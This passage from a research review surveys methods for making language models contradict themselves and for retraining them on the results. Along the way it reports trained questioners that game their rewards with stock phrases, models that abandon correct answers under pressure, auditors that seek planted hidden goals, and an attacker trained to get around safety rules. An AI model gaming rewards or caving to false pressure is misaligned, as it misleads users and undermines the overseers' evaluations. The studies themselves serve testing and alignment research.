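When a 2023 version of ChatGPT played both roles, a single examination caught 71% to 77% of false claims across four sets of factual questions. Of the claims it rejected, more than 80% were false on three of the sets, and about 75% were on the fourth. Simply asking ChatGPT whether it was sure exposed only 18% to 36% of its false claims.

Those figures don't show how much the rate of false alarms differed between sets. ChatGPT's claims were right 81% of the time on one set and 46% of the time on another. The published rates imply that the questioner wrongly rejected about 3% of the true claims on the first set and about 18% on the second. Some of these rejections may not reflect a real judgement, because the questioner gave no clear verdict in about 15% of ChatGPT's examinations and the researchers counted those as rejections.

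The questioner could also use its own knowledge to reject a claim without finding a contradiction. Cohen and colleagues said further analysis was needed to tell whether the questioner used the examination.

Its failures look like the consistent errors discussed earlier. The researchers read 96 examinations and found that when the questioner accepted a false claim, the answerer had usually supported it with at least one more false statement. For example, the answerer claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex, both of which are true of a cube.

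### Random and directed search

In chess, a search that bred new positions from earlier failures found large inconsistencies several times as often as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues saw a bigger contrast between targeted and random tests with a legal classifier, which read the facts of a case and predicted whether someone's human rights had been violated. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if it had been close to 50%. Rewording the fact given most weight in the classifier's internal calculations overturned half of its predictions of no violation, but only 7% of its predictions of a violation. They checked by hand that the rewording had kept the meaning. Choosing facts this way requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

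Some contradictions take little searching to find. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then changed each suspect's criminal record in 10 ways. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

They also compared two generations of OpenAI models as forecasters. The table gives the percentage of checks on which each model's answers were badly inconsistent. The last column is for GPT-4 when it was told to write out the opposite question first and answer both together.

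| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Under Bayes' rule, for any two events A and B, the probability of A given B times the probability of B must equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A. The researchers counted a gap of more than 0.04 between these products as bad, compared with 0.2 for the other checks, so the rows aren't comparable with each other. Still, GPT-4 improved much more on the two simple checks than on Bayes' rule. The instruction helped only with the check it was written for. It seemed to make results on the others worse, but that may be chance, since the Bayes figures come from only 51 sets of questions.

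In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) built a questioner that studies a forecaster's failures before writing new questions. They used a related check, that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. The forecaster first answered 100 existing sets of questions. The questioner then read the 10 sets with the worst inconsistencies, suggested causes and wrote questions on topics likely to produce the same failures. The researchers took five forecasts per question to reduce the effect of randomness. The questioner saw the results and tried again until it had 30 sets that scored above 0.30 for inconsistency, then wrote about 30 more like them.

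GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average inconsistency score of 0.33 when Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions and 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, wrote them. Scores on the Llama questions were about twice those on the original questions. As an example of what these scores mean, suppose a forecaster gives A a 50% chance and B a 50% chance if A happens. The chance of both should be 25%. A forecast of 45% would score about 0.33, and a forecast of 62% would score about 0.62.

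This is good evidence that a capable questioner can find a model's weaknesses without training. It doesn't show how inconsistent GPT-4o is on ordinary forecasts, because the procedure selected hard questions. The averages measure the size of the contradictions, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 also judged whether the questions were valid, so the stronger questioner may have faced a different standard.

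### Keeping the questions fair

Brown and colleagues applied their method to six subjects, and the judge models rejected 40% to 70% of the proposed questions, depending on the subject. The researchers checked one judge against 20 people on 20 questions about common misconceptions. The majority agreed with the judge every time, although two people agreed only 71% of the time on average. The researchers didn't run this check on the forecasting questions, which could be vague. One was about whether "misinformation cases" on social media would fall by more than 15%. A forecaster might reasonably interpret that phrase differently from one question to the next.

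Rewriting a question by the rules of formal logic leaves less room for this. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. Their program then used 20 types of rewriting to put the problem in logically equivalent form. For example, "All birds can fly" became "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". If the model's verdict changed, the checker reported a contradiction.

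Swapping words for near-synonyms is riskier. The premise "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". If a questioner replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, and a model should change its answer. The *LGMT* program avoids this by rewriting a symbolic version of each sentence and translating it back into English. The translation can still go wrong, but the researchers audited a sample of the reported contradictions and concluded that few were false.

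Contradictions were still common. The researchers sampled 3,091 pairs of problems for their tests, and a second paper, *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), reports results for a test set of the same size. The six models tested in *LGMT* changed their verdicts on 20.84% to 29.44% of the pairs. Showing models worked examples of step-by-step reasoning helped only partly. These questions are fairer than most, but the program chooses them without using a model's earlier answers, and it works only on problems that translate cleanly into logic.

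For looser questions, the checker usually has to be a model or a person. *PQR* (2026) tested a checker made of three reasoning models, which voted on whether a shopping assistant's answers were unhelpful. Judged against the consensus of three experts, it caught about 82% of the unhelpful answers, and about 78% of the answers it flagged were unhelpful. Helpfulness is vaguer than contradiction, so a checker for contradictions might do better. But if roughly one flag in five is wrong, a developer can't simply retrain the answerer on all the flagged answers.

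### Contradictions caused by pressure

A fair question and a perfect checker can still give a misleading result if the questioner challenges the answerer within one conversation. Suppose the answerer correctly says that a bridge opened in 1894. The questioner replies, "I don't think so, are you sure?", and the answerer apologises and changes the date to 1904. The two answers contradict each other, but the answerer may not have been uncertain about the date until the questioner disagreed.

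In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how often models change their answers when challenged. They gave ten models seven kinds of classification task and then challenged each answer in one of five ways. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. They changed 27% of answers after a plain "Are you sure?", 57% when the user added "I don't think so", and 54% when the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong. None of these challenges contains evidence about the task, so differences this large must come mostly from how the models react to disagreement.

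A changed answer is weak evidence that the original was wrong. Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. After a plain "Are you sure?", the models changed 36% of their wrong answers and 25% of their right ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and changes its answers at those rates, about 61% of the answers it changes were correct.

Those models are now old, but Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, found a similar weakness in newer ones. They told a model to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new conversation, they asked a model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument. They left out phrases such as "I think you're wrong" to separate the effect of the argument from that of social pressure. Seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 abandoned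 23.4%. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the models might keep their correct answers more often in normal use.

Even without being told "you're wrong", a model might change its answer because it takes the argument as a hint that the answer was wrong. One comparison shows that attributing the argument to the model also has an effect. When models saw the same arguments again with a note that they had written them in an earlier session, all seven changed their answers more often, by 7 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%. The arguments were identical, so the note must have caused the increase. A questioner that tells a model "earlier you argued the opposite" may therefore help to cause the contradiction it is meant to find.

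Averaged across models, the rate also varied by subject, from about 21% on elementary mathematics to 81% on moral disputes. Some of the moral questions may have more than one defensible answer, in which case changing the answer is not really an error.

Nikeghbal and colleagues also tried a simple form of directed search. For each question, they pooled the arguments that different models had written and picked the one that had changed the most models' answers. This raised the average rate from about 50% to 62%. Part of that gain is automatic, because they chose the arguments using the same models they then reported on. GPT-5.1's rate changed by only 2.4 points, which could be chance. Still, the result suggests a risk in rewarding a questioner for every changed answer, for instance through reinforcement learning. The questioner could earn its reward by writing persuasive arguments for false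 answers, without ever finding a question on which the answerer was already confused.

### Starting a new conversation for each question

Researchers can ask the answerer each question in a new conversation to separate inconsistencies it already had from ones caused by the questioning. The questioner can use every reply to choose the next question, but the answerer sees no earlier answers and no sign that anyone disagrees. If it says in one conversation that a bridge opened in 1894 and in another that the bridge didn't exist in 1900, it can't be giving in to someone who doubted its first answer.

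Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models judge a rival answer differently when a user presents it in conversation. They collected questions on which two models disagreed, along with each model's reasoning. In one version, a model gave its answer and a user replied with the other model's answer and reasoning. In the other, the same model saw both answers side by side in a new prompt and had to choose the more accurate one. The models accepted the rival answer more often when it came from a user as a follow-up. Casual replies such as "The answer should be C" also swayed them more than formal critiques, even when the casual replies gave little or no reasoning.

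Even in a new conversation, a leading question can put pressure on the model. For example, "Surely there was no bridge there in 1905?" encourages it to say yes. A model that tends to agree will contradict itself on almost any pair of opposite yes-or-no questions, whatever it knows about the subject. Neutral wording helps, as does asking for a date instead of a yes or no. The questioner should also repeat some questions word for word, as Fluri and colleagues did, to see how often the answers vary by chance.

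Users do argue with models, so developers may still want to measure separately how a model behaves under pressure. If a model changes 10% of its answers when asked again in a new conversation and 30% after a challenge, the challenge accounts for about 20 percentage points. Unstable answers and giving in to pressure may need different fixes, because a model can have stable knowledge and still give in too easily.

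A shared conversation can also hide contradictions, because the answerer can make its new answers consistent with its earlier ones. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the answerer could see its original claim throughout. When ChatGPT was both questioner and answerer, leaving out the follow-up rounds lowered the share of false claims caught by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the useful questions were in the first batch, which the questioner wrote before seeing any replies. The questioner could have asked these in separate conversations, which might have caught some of the false claims that the answerer managed to defend.

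## Experiments that train the questioner

A prompted questioner can use the answerer's past failures, but its weights never change, so it starts every new search with the same skill. Training can improve that skill. Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a questioner that made a chatbot contradict itself. The reward depended only on contradictions, so nobody had to supply correct answers.

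### Teaching a chatbot to trip itself up

The answerer was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 365 million parameters. The questioner was the same chatbot with a small block of trainable numbers placed before the conversation to steer what it wrote next. The questioner read part of a conversation and wrote the next message. The researchers then removed the block, and the ordinary chatbot replied. A detector trained on 27,000 examples of dialogue scored how strongly the reply contradicted the earlier conversation.

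The questioner's reward was:

R(x) = r(y) − KL(x)

Here x is the questioner's message and y is the chatbot's reply. The term r(y) is the detector's raw score for "contradiction", before the detector converts it to a probability. The term KL(x) is a penalty for drifting away from how the chatbot normally writes:

KL(x) = β × log [p(x with the addition) / p(x without it)]

If the addition makes a message 100 times as likely and β is at its starting value of 0.2, the penalty is about 0.92. Training then adjusted β to keep the drift near a set level. Without the penalty, the questioner could write any nonsense that scored well.

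Yu and Sagae also trained questioners to draw offensive or otherwise unsafe replies. A questioner can often get an offensive reply by sending an offensive message. To discourage this, they tried subtracting a further term from the reward, w × r(x), where r(x) is the safety detector's score for the questioner's own message and w was 0.2. Human raters judged 23.68% of the questioner's messages unsafe without this term and 17.11% with it, close to the 16.45% for an untrained questioner. The chatbot's replies were no safer, as raters judged 22.37% unsafe without the term and 26.32% with it.

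They left this term out of the contradiction reward because an inconsistent message doesn't necessarily lead to an inconsistent reply. That reward therefore didn't penalise unfair questions that read naturally.

Human raters found contradictions in 12.56% of replies to the untrained questioner and 28.14% of replies to the trained one. With roughly 200 replies in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Prompts selected by people drew contradictions in 65.33% of replies, but these prompts had already drawn contradictions before, so the figure excludes people's failed attempts and is an upper bound. Yu and Sagae attribute part of the gap to their questioner's longer messages, which left less room for the earlier conversation in the chatbot's short memory.

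The researchers trained the successful questioner on the same conversations they used to test it. Training on other conversations raised the detector's average estimate of the chance of a contradiction only from 18.24% to 19.55%, while training on the test conversations raised it to 25.49%. Yu and Sagae defend the comparison by pointing out that training used no human labels and that they didn't use the reward to choose when to stop training. That is a good answer to the charge of picking the best result, but the questioner may have learned only what works on the few hundred conversations it trained on.

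The trained questioner's messages also helped to improve a contradiction detector on real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers had the old detector label the chatbot's replies to those messages, then trained a new detector on the labels. They compared the two using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of contradictions a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 rose from 59.05 to 67.68. Using replies to the untrained questioner raised it only to 61.36, so most of the gain came from training the questioner. The new detector had also trained on the opening parts of the test conversations, which may have raised its score. On dialogues written entirely by people, it did much worse than the old detector, with an F1 of 76.04 compared with 93.45.

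### How a questioner games its reward

Yu and Sagae used the contradiction questioner from step 61 of training, when its reward was still rising and its messages still read about as naturally as at the start. By around step 80, the questioner had begun to rely on stock phrases such as "You are not ...", "How long have you ..." and "I don't understand you ...". These messages drew more contradictions but were less coherent and less varied. A flat denial may work because the chatbot tends to go along with whatever the other speaker said last. If so, a flat denial earns the reward in almost any conversation, and more training just makes the questioner use it more often.

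In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got much larger gains from an even narrower questioner. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to make larger models abandon correct answers to 73 factual and common-sense questions. The questioner saw the answer and sent one or two messages in the same conversation. Its reward depended on how likely the answerer was to write "I made a mistake" or a similar phrase. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the answerer gave in, along with results for messages from an existing benchmark.

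| Answerer | Existing benchmark | Untrained questioner | Trained, one message | Trained, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.6% | 2.7% | 58.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 1.4% | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2.7% | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 1.4% | 35.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 1.4% | 18.3% | 20.6% |

The questioners were tested on the same questions they were trained on, as in Yu and Sagae. This overlap matters less here because questioners trained on only one of the 73 questions still succeeded about 30% of the time on average against Mistral. Their tactics worked on other questions because they depended little on a question's topic.

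Against Llama, every message from the trained questioner followed the pattern "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Against Qwen3 8B, every message began with "Wait a minute" and accused the model of mixing up two concepts. One conversation began with a correct answer about the running time of binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The answer came from the benchmark but was presented to Llama as its own earlier reply. The questioner told Llama it was wrong without giving a reason. Llama admitted a mistake, then repeated the same formula for the average case.

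These contradictions come from pressure, like those Laban and colleagues got by asking "Are you sure?" The questioner earned its reward for the apology alone. Huang and colleagues also switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, so those models might resist pressure better in normal use.

In a second task, the questioner tried to make the answerer forget a preference that the user had mentioned earlier, such as a dislike of brown furniture. This is closer to a fair consistency check, because the questioner doesn't need to dispute anything. With two messages, the trained questioner succeeded 13% to 25% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for an untrained one. But the existing benchmark's messages succeeded 35% to 40% of the time against the three smaller answerers, and the trained questioner did better than the benchmark only against the two larger answerers. The test used only 20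 conversations, so these figures are rough.

### Keeping the questions valid

A valid question is clear and answerable, and contradictory responses to it reveal a real error. Invalid questions are a bigger problem for a trained questioner than for a prompted one, because training reinforces any type of question that earns a reward.

A questioner can easily earn a reward by asking ambiguous questions. "Has the bridge been open since 1894?" could mean that it first opened in that year or that it has never closed since. An answerer can say yes in one conversation and no in another without being wrong. Basing each question on a supplied text removes much of this ambiguity. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) prompts a model to write misleading questions that a reader could still answer from the text alone. However, such questions mostly test how well the answerer reads rather than what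 it knows.

A stronger model can also serve as a reference. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) describes a search that gives a strong and a weak model the same document and revises questions to increase their disagreement. When they disagree, the weak model is probably wrong. But developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to compare against, and two models can also disagree because a question is ambiguous.

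A question with a false premise can still be fair, because the answerer can correct the premise. If a questioner asks when a bridge reopened after its collapse in 1903, the answerer can reply that it never collapsed. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process audio, includes such questions for this reason. It treats an answer as sound if it corrects the premise or says that nobody can establish the requested detail. The checker then has to interpret free-form replies and know which premises are false. It can check a claim about a recording against the recording itself, but it may have no such reference for most claims about the world.

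The checker's errors matter more as real contradictions become rarer. Suppose 1 question in 100 exposes a real contradiction, and the checker also wrongly flags 2 in 100 pairs of consistent answers. About two-thirds of the rewards then go to questions that exposed nothing. Training will produce more questions that fool the checker, since they are the easiest way to earn more reward. Yu and Sagae's questioner had many opportunities to fool its checker, because its reward came from the old detector, which had an F1 of only 59.05 on conversations with chatbots.

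One precaution is to measure success with a different checker from the one used in training. For the task about preferences, Huang and colleagues trained their questioner with an 8-billion-parameter judge model and tested it with a 14-billion-parameter one. They also labelled 201 examples by hand and found that 94% of the violations their checker flagged were real, and that it caught 83% of all violations. Hand-labelling takes time, and two judge models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

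Developers can also penalise invalid attempts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a model that writes faulty reasoning steps to fool a judge model. A program compares each step with a reference solution to check whether it is wrong. The first model gets a reward of 1 for an error that fools the judge, 0 for an error that the judge catches, and −1 for a step that is correct.

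A questioner could have a similar reward, with 1 for a contradiction on a valid question, 0 for consistent answers and −1 for an invalid question. Yu and colleagues gave their paraphrasing questioner 0 for both invalid and unsuccessful questions, so there was no penalty for trying a doubtful one. But a penalty can make a questioner too cautious. If a difficult type of question exposes a contradiction 20% of the time and is invalid 30% of the time, its average reward is −0.1. An easy question that never exposes a contradiction earns 0, so training would favour it.

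### Keeping the questions varied

A questioner that maximises its average reward has no reason to vary its questions. If one tactic succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, it earns the most reward by always using the first, even if the second reveals a different weakness.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains its model, which writes prompts to draw toxic replies, to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. With only the two tactics above, the model would use them about 57% and 43% of the time. It would find both weaknesses, but its overall success rate would fall from 80% to about 71%.

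Developers can instead give the questioner a bonus reward for questions that differ from earlier ones. But a model can earn the bonus by rewording the same few tactics, as *PIPETTE* (2026) reports for models trained to attack AI agents. *CoFiBreak* (2026) addresses this by having a judge model identify the tactic behind each message and rewarding variety in tactics. The attacker it trained to get around safety rules found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful tactics as the best competing method. The judge model cost about $24 per training run, and the method can't add new tactics to its list during training.

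Questions can also be varied but unlike anything a user would write. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated user of a mental-health chatbot against a second model that tried to tell it apart from real users. This restored some of the variety in vocabulary that earlier training had removed. The rates of different failures in the simulated conversations correlated strongly with the rates in real ones. A questioner trained this way might better show how often ordinary users run into contradictions, but developers would need real conversations to compare it with.

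### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) built variety into training itself. They trained investigator models to find prompts that make an answerer produce a specified response or behaviour. The same training could serve a questioner that looks for contradictions, though these investigators don't. Developers could ask the answerer a neutral question, then give the investigator the opposite of its answer as the target.

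The researchers first train the investigator to predict ordinary prompts from the answerer's responses to them, using a million pairs in one experiment. The prompts it writes are usually on the right topic but often fail to produce the exact target response. The investigator therefore writes several prompts for each target, and the researchers compare how likely each one makes the target response. They then use direct preference optimization to train the investigator to favour the more effective prompts.

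At this point, some investigators settled on a trick. To get a given sentence, they wrote "repeat after me" followed by the sentence. The researchers then trained a new investigator with a reward that penalised prompts the earlier ones would have written:

reward = log p(response | prompt) − λ × log q(prompt | response)

The first term is higher when the prompt makes the target response more likely. In the second term, q is the average probability that the earlier investigators would write the same prompt for that response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A "repeat after me" prompt has a high q, so it loses reward, and the new investigator has to find another tactic. One later investigator wrote headings or summaries that led naturally into the target text. The researchers repeated this training for several rounds and kept all the investigators.

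They measured variety by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its output over more possibilities. Preference training reduced entropy from 0.90 to 0.40, but the combined set of investigators reached 1.43. The set's prompts were less effective on average than those of the investigator with preference training alone, but its best attempt at each target was more effective. This tradeoff suits a questioner meant to find rare errors, because only one of its attempts needs to succeed.

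Li and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B state common misconceptions. Given 25 attempts at each misconception, the investigator succeeded on 81.7% of them after only the reversed training and 85.2% after the full procedure. Pooling three rounds, for 75 attempts in total, raised this to 93%. Most of the success on this task therefore came from the reversed training, and some of the later gain came from making more attempts.

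Some of these successes are doubtful. One prompt was a first-person story by someone turning into a vampire after a bite. Llama continued the story, and the researchers presented this as an example of the false belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires. An investigator that had to make a model contradict its statement that vampires don't exist could appear to succeed with the same prompt, without exposing any confusion. Li and colleagues also saw some investigators exploit the judge models' errors. Too many rounds of preference training could make investigators write gibberish.

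It is difficult to train a questioner to find very rare contradictions. If the answerer contradicts itself once in 10,000 attempts, almost every attempt gets no reward, even those that came close. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on work at the research lab Transluce, describes a smoother reward. A second model proposes responses that show the target behaviour, and the questioner gets partial credit based on how likely the answerer would be to give them. This method also gives a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

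### Auditors and interviewers

Researchers have also built auditors, models that question another model to uncover hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. Many improve without changes to their weights. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an Anthropic agent that chats with a model, analyses data and examines the model's internals. It tended to fixate on its early guesses and identified a model's hidden goal in only 13% of attempts. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The copies took different lines of inquiry, so the developers got variety by using more computation instead of a more complicated reward.

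*BLOOM-WILT* describes an auditor that revises its conversational strategy after reading the scores of earlier attempts. This auditor beat a baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of answerer and behaviour. The method also makes the answerer's relevant responses come up sooner, so better questions may explain only part of the improvement.

*Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an interviewer to assess skills rather than expose failures. The interviewer chooses what to ask simulated people, and another model uses their answers to decide whether they have a particular skill. The simulated people always answer truthfully, so the interviewer gets no practice at catching lies. But it is trained to help reach a correct conclusion about the person, whereas Huang and colleagues' questioner only had to make the answerer say a particular phrase.

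An interrogator of AI models could have a similar goal if developers knew what it should discover. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for testing auditors. The researchers planted these behaviours, so they can check whether an auditor identifies the right one. They tested auditors that were given tools, but did not train questioners on the models. If developers trained a questioner this way, they could reward it only for naming the hidden behaviour correctly, not for pressuring the answerer into an apology.

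## Training the answerer on the contradictions found

Once a questioner has found contradictions, developers can use them to retrain the answerer. If they know the correct answers, they can train the answerer to give those. Otherwise, they can only train it to agree with itself, and it may become consistent only on the kinds of checks used in training. Its answers may also agree with each other more often without being correct more often.

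### Penalising the worst contradiction

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, built a search for contradictions into the training of small neural networks. Each network read two sentences, A and B, and gave three probabilities: that A entails B (if A is true, B must be), that A contradicts B, and that they are neutral (B might be true). The networks' answers should obey five rules:

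- Every sentence entails itself.
- If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A.
- If A entails B, then B does not contradict A.
- If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A.
- If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

Each rule has the form "body implies head". In the rule about contradiction going both ways, the body is "A contradicts B" and the head is "B contradicts A". The inconsistency loss measures how badly a set of sentences breaks a rule:

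inconsistency loss = max(0, p(body) − p(head))

Here p is the probability the network gives. The loss is zero whenever the head is at least as probable as the body. If the body has two parts, as in the rule about A, B and C, p(body) is the smaller of their probabilities. The loss measures how badly the network breaks a rule, not just whether it does, so a search can use it to track its progress towards a contradiction.

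Training then minimises this total:

ordinary loss + λ × (largest inconsistency loss an adversary can find)

The ordinary loss measures the network's errors on human-labelled examples, and λ sets how much contradictions count. The objective is called min-max because the adversary chooses sentences that maximize the inconsistency loss, while training changes the network's weights to minimize the total loss.

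The adversary could succeed with gibberish, so the search keeps only plausible sentences. A separate language model measures each sentence's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict, and the search rejects sentences above a set threshold. The five rules hold whatever the sentences are about, so this adversary also has less room to ask invalid questions than a questioner that can ask anything.

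Minervini and Riedel's adversary is a search procedure, not a trained model. It starts with sentences from the training data or the language model and searches for small edits that raise the inconsistency loss. An edit can change a word, delete a phrase or insert a phrase from another sentence.

For each batch of labelled examples, the procedure searches for sentences on which the current network breaks the rules, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the combined loss. It repeats the search each time because the last adjustment may have removed the old contradictions and created new ones. In practice, the procedure adds up the losses from several sets of sentences instead of using only the largest loss. Minervini and Riedel started with networks that had already learned the task and trained them this way for 10 passes through the data.

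### Which answer should change?

Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 that sentence A contradicts sentence B and 0.2 that B contradicts A. The inconsistency loss is the difference, 0.7. Training can reduce it to zero by raising the 0.2 to 0.9, lowering the 0.9 to 0.2, or moving both to 0.55. The network should raise the lower number if the sentences contradict each other and lower the higher one if they don't, but the inconsistency loss doesn't favor the correct change because all three reduce it equally.

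One contradiction the search found shows how this training could go wrong. A network judged that a sentence about a boy drinking from a water fountain entails "A male is getting a drink of water", and that this second sentence entails "A man is getting a drink of water". But it correctly judged that the sentence about the boy doesn't entail the one about the man. Its mistake was the second judgement, because a male can be a boy. Training could correct that mistake, but it could also remove the contradiction by making the network wrongly judge that the sentence about the boy entails the one about the man.

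A network could obey all five rules by answering "entailment" for every pair of sentences. The ordinary loss prevents this, because many of the labelled examples are neutral or contradictory. The labels also help determine which answer should change. If people have labelled A as contradicting B, lowering the network's 0.9 would increase the ordinary loss, so raising the 0.2 instead gives a lower total loss. Developers without any correct answers would not have this help.

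### Gains on the contradictory cases

Before adversarial training, Minervini and Riedel's three networks often gave inconsistent judgements. When they classified A as contradicting B, they failed to classify B as contradicting A in 9.84% to 46.17% of cases, depending on the network. The least accurate network also failed to classify a sentence as entailing itself for 23.76% of sentences. The training greatly reduced such inconsistencies.

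The researchers also tested whether accuracy rose, using test sets built from each network's worst contradictions. They took the sentence pairs with the highest inconsistency loss from the test portion of SNLI, a standard dataset, then added each pair in reverse order and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. The least accurate network improved from 51.5% to 92.5% accuracy on the set built from its own 100 worst pairs, and from 56.25% to 85.42% on a set built from another network's worst pairs. Because people had labelled these pairs, the gains show that the network's answers had become more accurate as well as more consistent.

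Accuracy on the standard tests changed much less. The least accurate network gained 2.7 percentage points on one of the two tests. The other gains were between 0.1 and 0.6 points, which Minervini and Riedel said might not be significant. They suspected that networks already did well on these tests by exploiting quirks in the data. Another likely reason for the small gains is that half of each adversarial set consists of reversed pairs, which the standard tests don't deliberately include.

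The adversarial sets used new sentences but the same rules as training, so they don't show whether a model trained on one rule would follow another.

That matters because models can do well on one kind of check and badly on another. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all the reformulations of a question only 60.3% of the time. It did 26.3 percentage points better on simple changes of grammar than on the hardest logical rewriting, so training such a model on simple rewordings would probably leave most of its contradictions in place. Letting it reason before answering raised its consistency to 85.4%, so some of these contradictions can be removed without retraining.

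### Training on answers that already agree

A model can also contradict itself by rejecting its own answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained models to avoid this without an adversary or any correct answers. They asked a model a question, asked the same model to judge its answer, and kept only the cases where the answer and the judgement agreed. They fine-tuned the model on those cases, then repeated the process with the fine-tuned model.

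A model could pass this check by approving everything. To prevent that, the researchers sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, which the model should reject. On other tasks, they had the model choose between two options and shuffled their order.

The tests used Alpaca-30B, a 2023 model with 30 billion parameters, and six tasks ranging from arithmetic and trivia to rewriting sentences in a given style. The table shows simple averages over these tasks.

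| | Answers and judgements agree | Quality of answers | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| After one round | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| After two rounds | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| After three rounds | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on all the cases, including those that disagreed, left consistency at 63.4%, so the improvement depended on the filtering. Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first round. After that, consistency kept rising, but accuracy hardly improved and then fell.

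The gap was widest on a number puzzle in which the model had to change exactly one number in an equation to reach a new total. Between the first and third rounds, consistency on this task rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while the share of puzzles solved fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. This may be because the judging question covered only whether the new equation was correct, so an answer that changed two numbers could pass without solving the puzzle.

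Filtering can improve accuracy because the model is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. On arithmetic, Alpaca-30B started with 66% of its answers right and 72% of its judgements right. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, it would give a right answer and approve it about 48% of the time, and give a wrong answer and approve it about 10% of the time. About 83% of the approved answers would then be right, and filtering did raise the accuracy of its answers to 83%.

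The assumption that mistakes are independent often fails. If a model has learned a falsehood, it will probably both generate it and judge it correct. This may be why filtering barely improved the answers to trivia questions. After three rounds, Alpaca-30B answered 67.5% of them correctly, up from 66.3%, but fine-tuning without the filter did slightly better, at 68.4%.

Filtering also helps less when the model is weak. For Alpaca-7B, a smaller version, it raised the accuracy of arithmetic answers from 39.3% to only 42.7%. After training, the model's judgements were more accurate, but the accuracy of its answers fell from 39% to 37%. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues (2023) suggested that a model's initial answers and judgements can be too poor for agreement between them to identify good training data.

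The gains in consistency extended to new material. Alpaca-30B's consistency rose from 65.9% to 87.1% on writing styles it had not trained on, and from 71.4% to 86.1% on a new set of factual questions. Both tests still checked only whether the model agreed with its own answer. They did not cover other kinds of consistency, such as whether it contradicted itself on logically related questions.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure, comparing a model's probability of giving an answer with its probability of approving it across a whole list of candidate answers. Training narrowed the gap between the two by 31.8% on average, and the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data.

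However, the two probabilities can differ for good reason. If someone asks for the name of a fruit, "apple" and "kumquat" are both correct, and a model should approve both. But it can give only one, usually "apple". Forcing the two probabilities to match could make the model less likely to approve "kumquat". *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) warns that earlier methods risk suppressing correct answers. It proposes adjusting each answer's score according to how likely the model is to give that answer when asked for an incorrect one. With this correction, the model's probabilities of giving each answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the strongest earlier method, by up to 7.3 percentage points of AUROC.

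### Adjusting forecasts until they agree

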